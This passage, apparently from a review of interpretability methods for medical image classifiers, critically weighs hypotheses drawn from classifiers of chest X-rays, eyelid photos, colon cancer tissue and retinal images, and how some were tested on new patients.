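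The panel's explanation of another result is less convincing. Lang and colleagues found that higher collarbones in chest X-rays made a prediction of Black race less likely. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at a patient's bedside, and Black patients are more often in hospital, so the panel expected the opposite. It then suggested that white patients might be overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this dataset. That may be right, and repeating the analysis separately for each type of X-ray would be an easy way to check.

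The hypothesis about pale eyelids is the most interesting medically. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. However, the hypothesis came from the weakest of the eight classifiers. Given one person with high blood sugar and one without, this classifier ranks them correctly only 70% of the time. Lang and colleagues had aimed for about 80%, which four of the eight classifiers did not reach. Makeup or irritation could also affect eyelid colour.

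Lang and colleagues state that their method wasn't designed to establish causes. Their edits are still decent evidence about what affects the classifiers, as long as each edit changes only what the panel saw. But the generator's training depends on the classifier's output, so the generator might also learn to alter the prediction with patterns too faint to see. Only studies of patients can show whether pale eyelids are a sign of diabetes. Lang and colleagues suggest retraining the classifiers on different data, or training separate ones for bedside and standard X-rays, but report doing neither.

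### Testing a hypothesis on new patients

None of these studies confirmed a new medical hypothesis in independent patients. The closest examples come from studies that examined a network without using concept vectors.

The strongest example concerns colon cancer. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes how researchers trained a network to predict patients' survival from tissue images without telling it which features to use. By examining the network, they found a new feature, tumour cells close to fat cells. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether people could use it. Two pathologists learned the feature from examples and looked for it under the microscope in tissue from 258 patients at an Italian hospital. These patients' tissue hadn't been used to discover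 the feature, and the pathologists didn't know who had survived.

The feature was widespread in 63 patients. The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether it was widespread. After adjustment for the stage of the cancer, these patients' risk of dying at any given time was 1.87 times that of patients without the feature (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Further adjustment for age, tumour grade and other factors lowered the ratio only slightly, to 1.79. The evidence is weaker for deaths from the cancer itself, since there were only 36. The study doesn't show that the fat cells cause worse outcomes, but a doctor could use the feature to estimate risk even if they don't.

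In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues were especially careful to test their hypotheses on new images. They trained a network to predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists can't normally do. They then used heatmaps and other visualizations to form 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine were significant in 100 new images, and five of those were significant again in another 400, after correction for multiple tests. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more nodes and branches, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc.

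The new images came from different patients but from a hospital that had also supplied training images, so a test at another hospital would be valuable. Delavari and colleagues also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a short training session. The ophthalmologists had performed at about chance level before the session and improved considerably afterward.

These results show that men's and women's eyes differ, but not that the network relies on those differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still calls the specific features behind such predictions "elusive". Editing the length of the vessels or the darkness around the optic disc in the images, and measuring how much the network's prediction changes, would help determine whether it uses these features.
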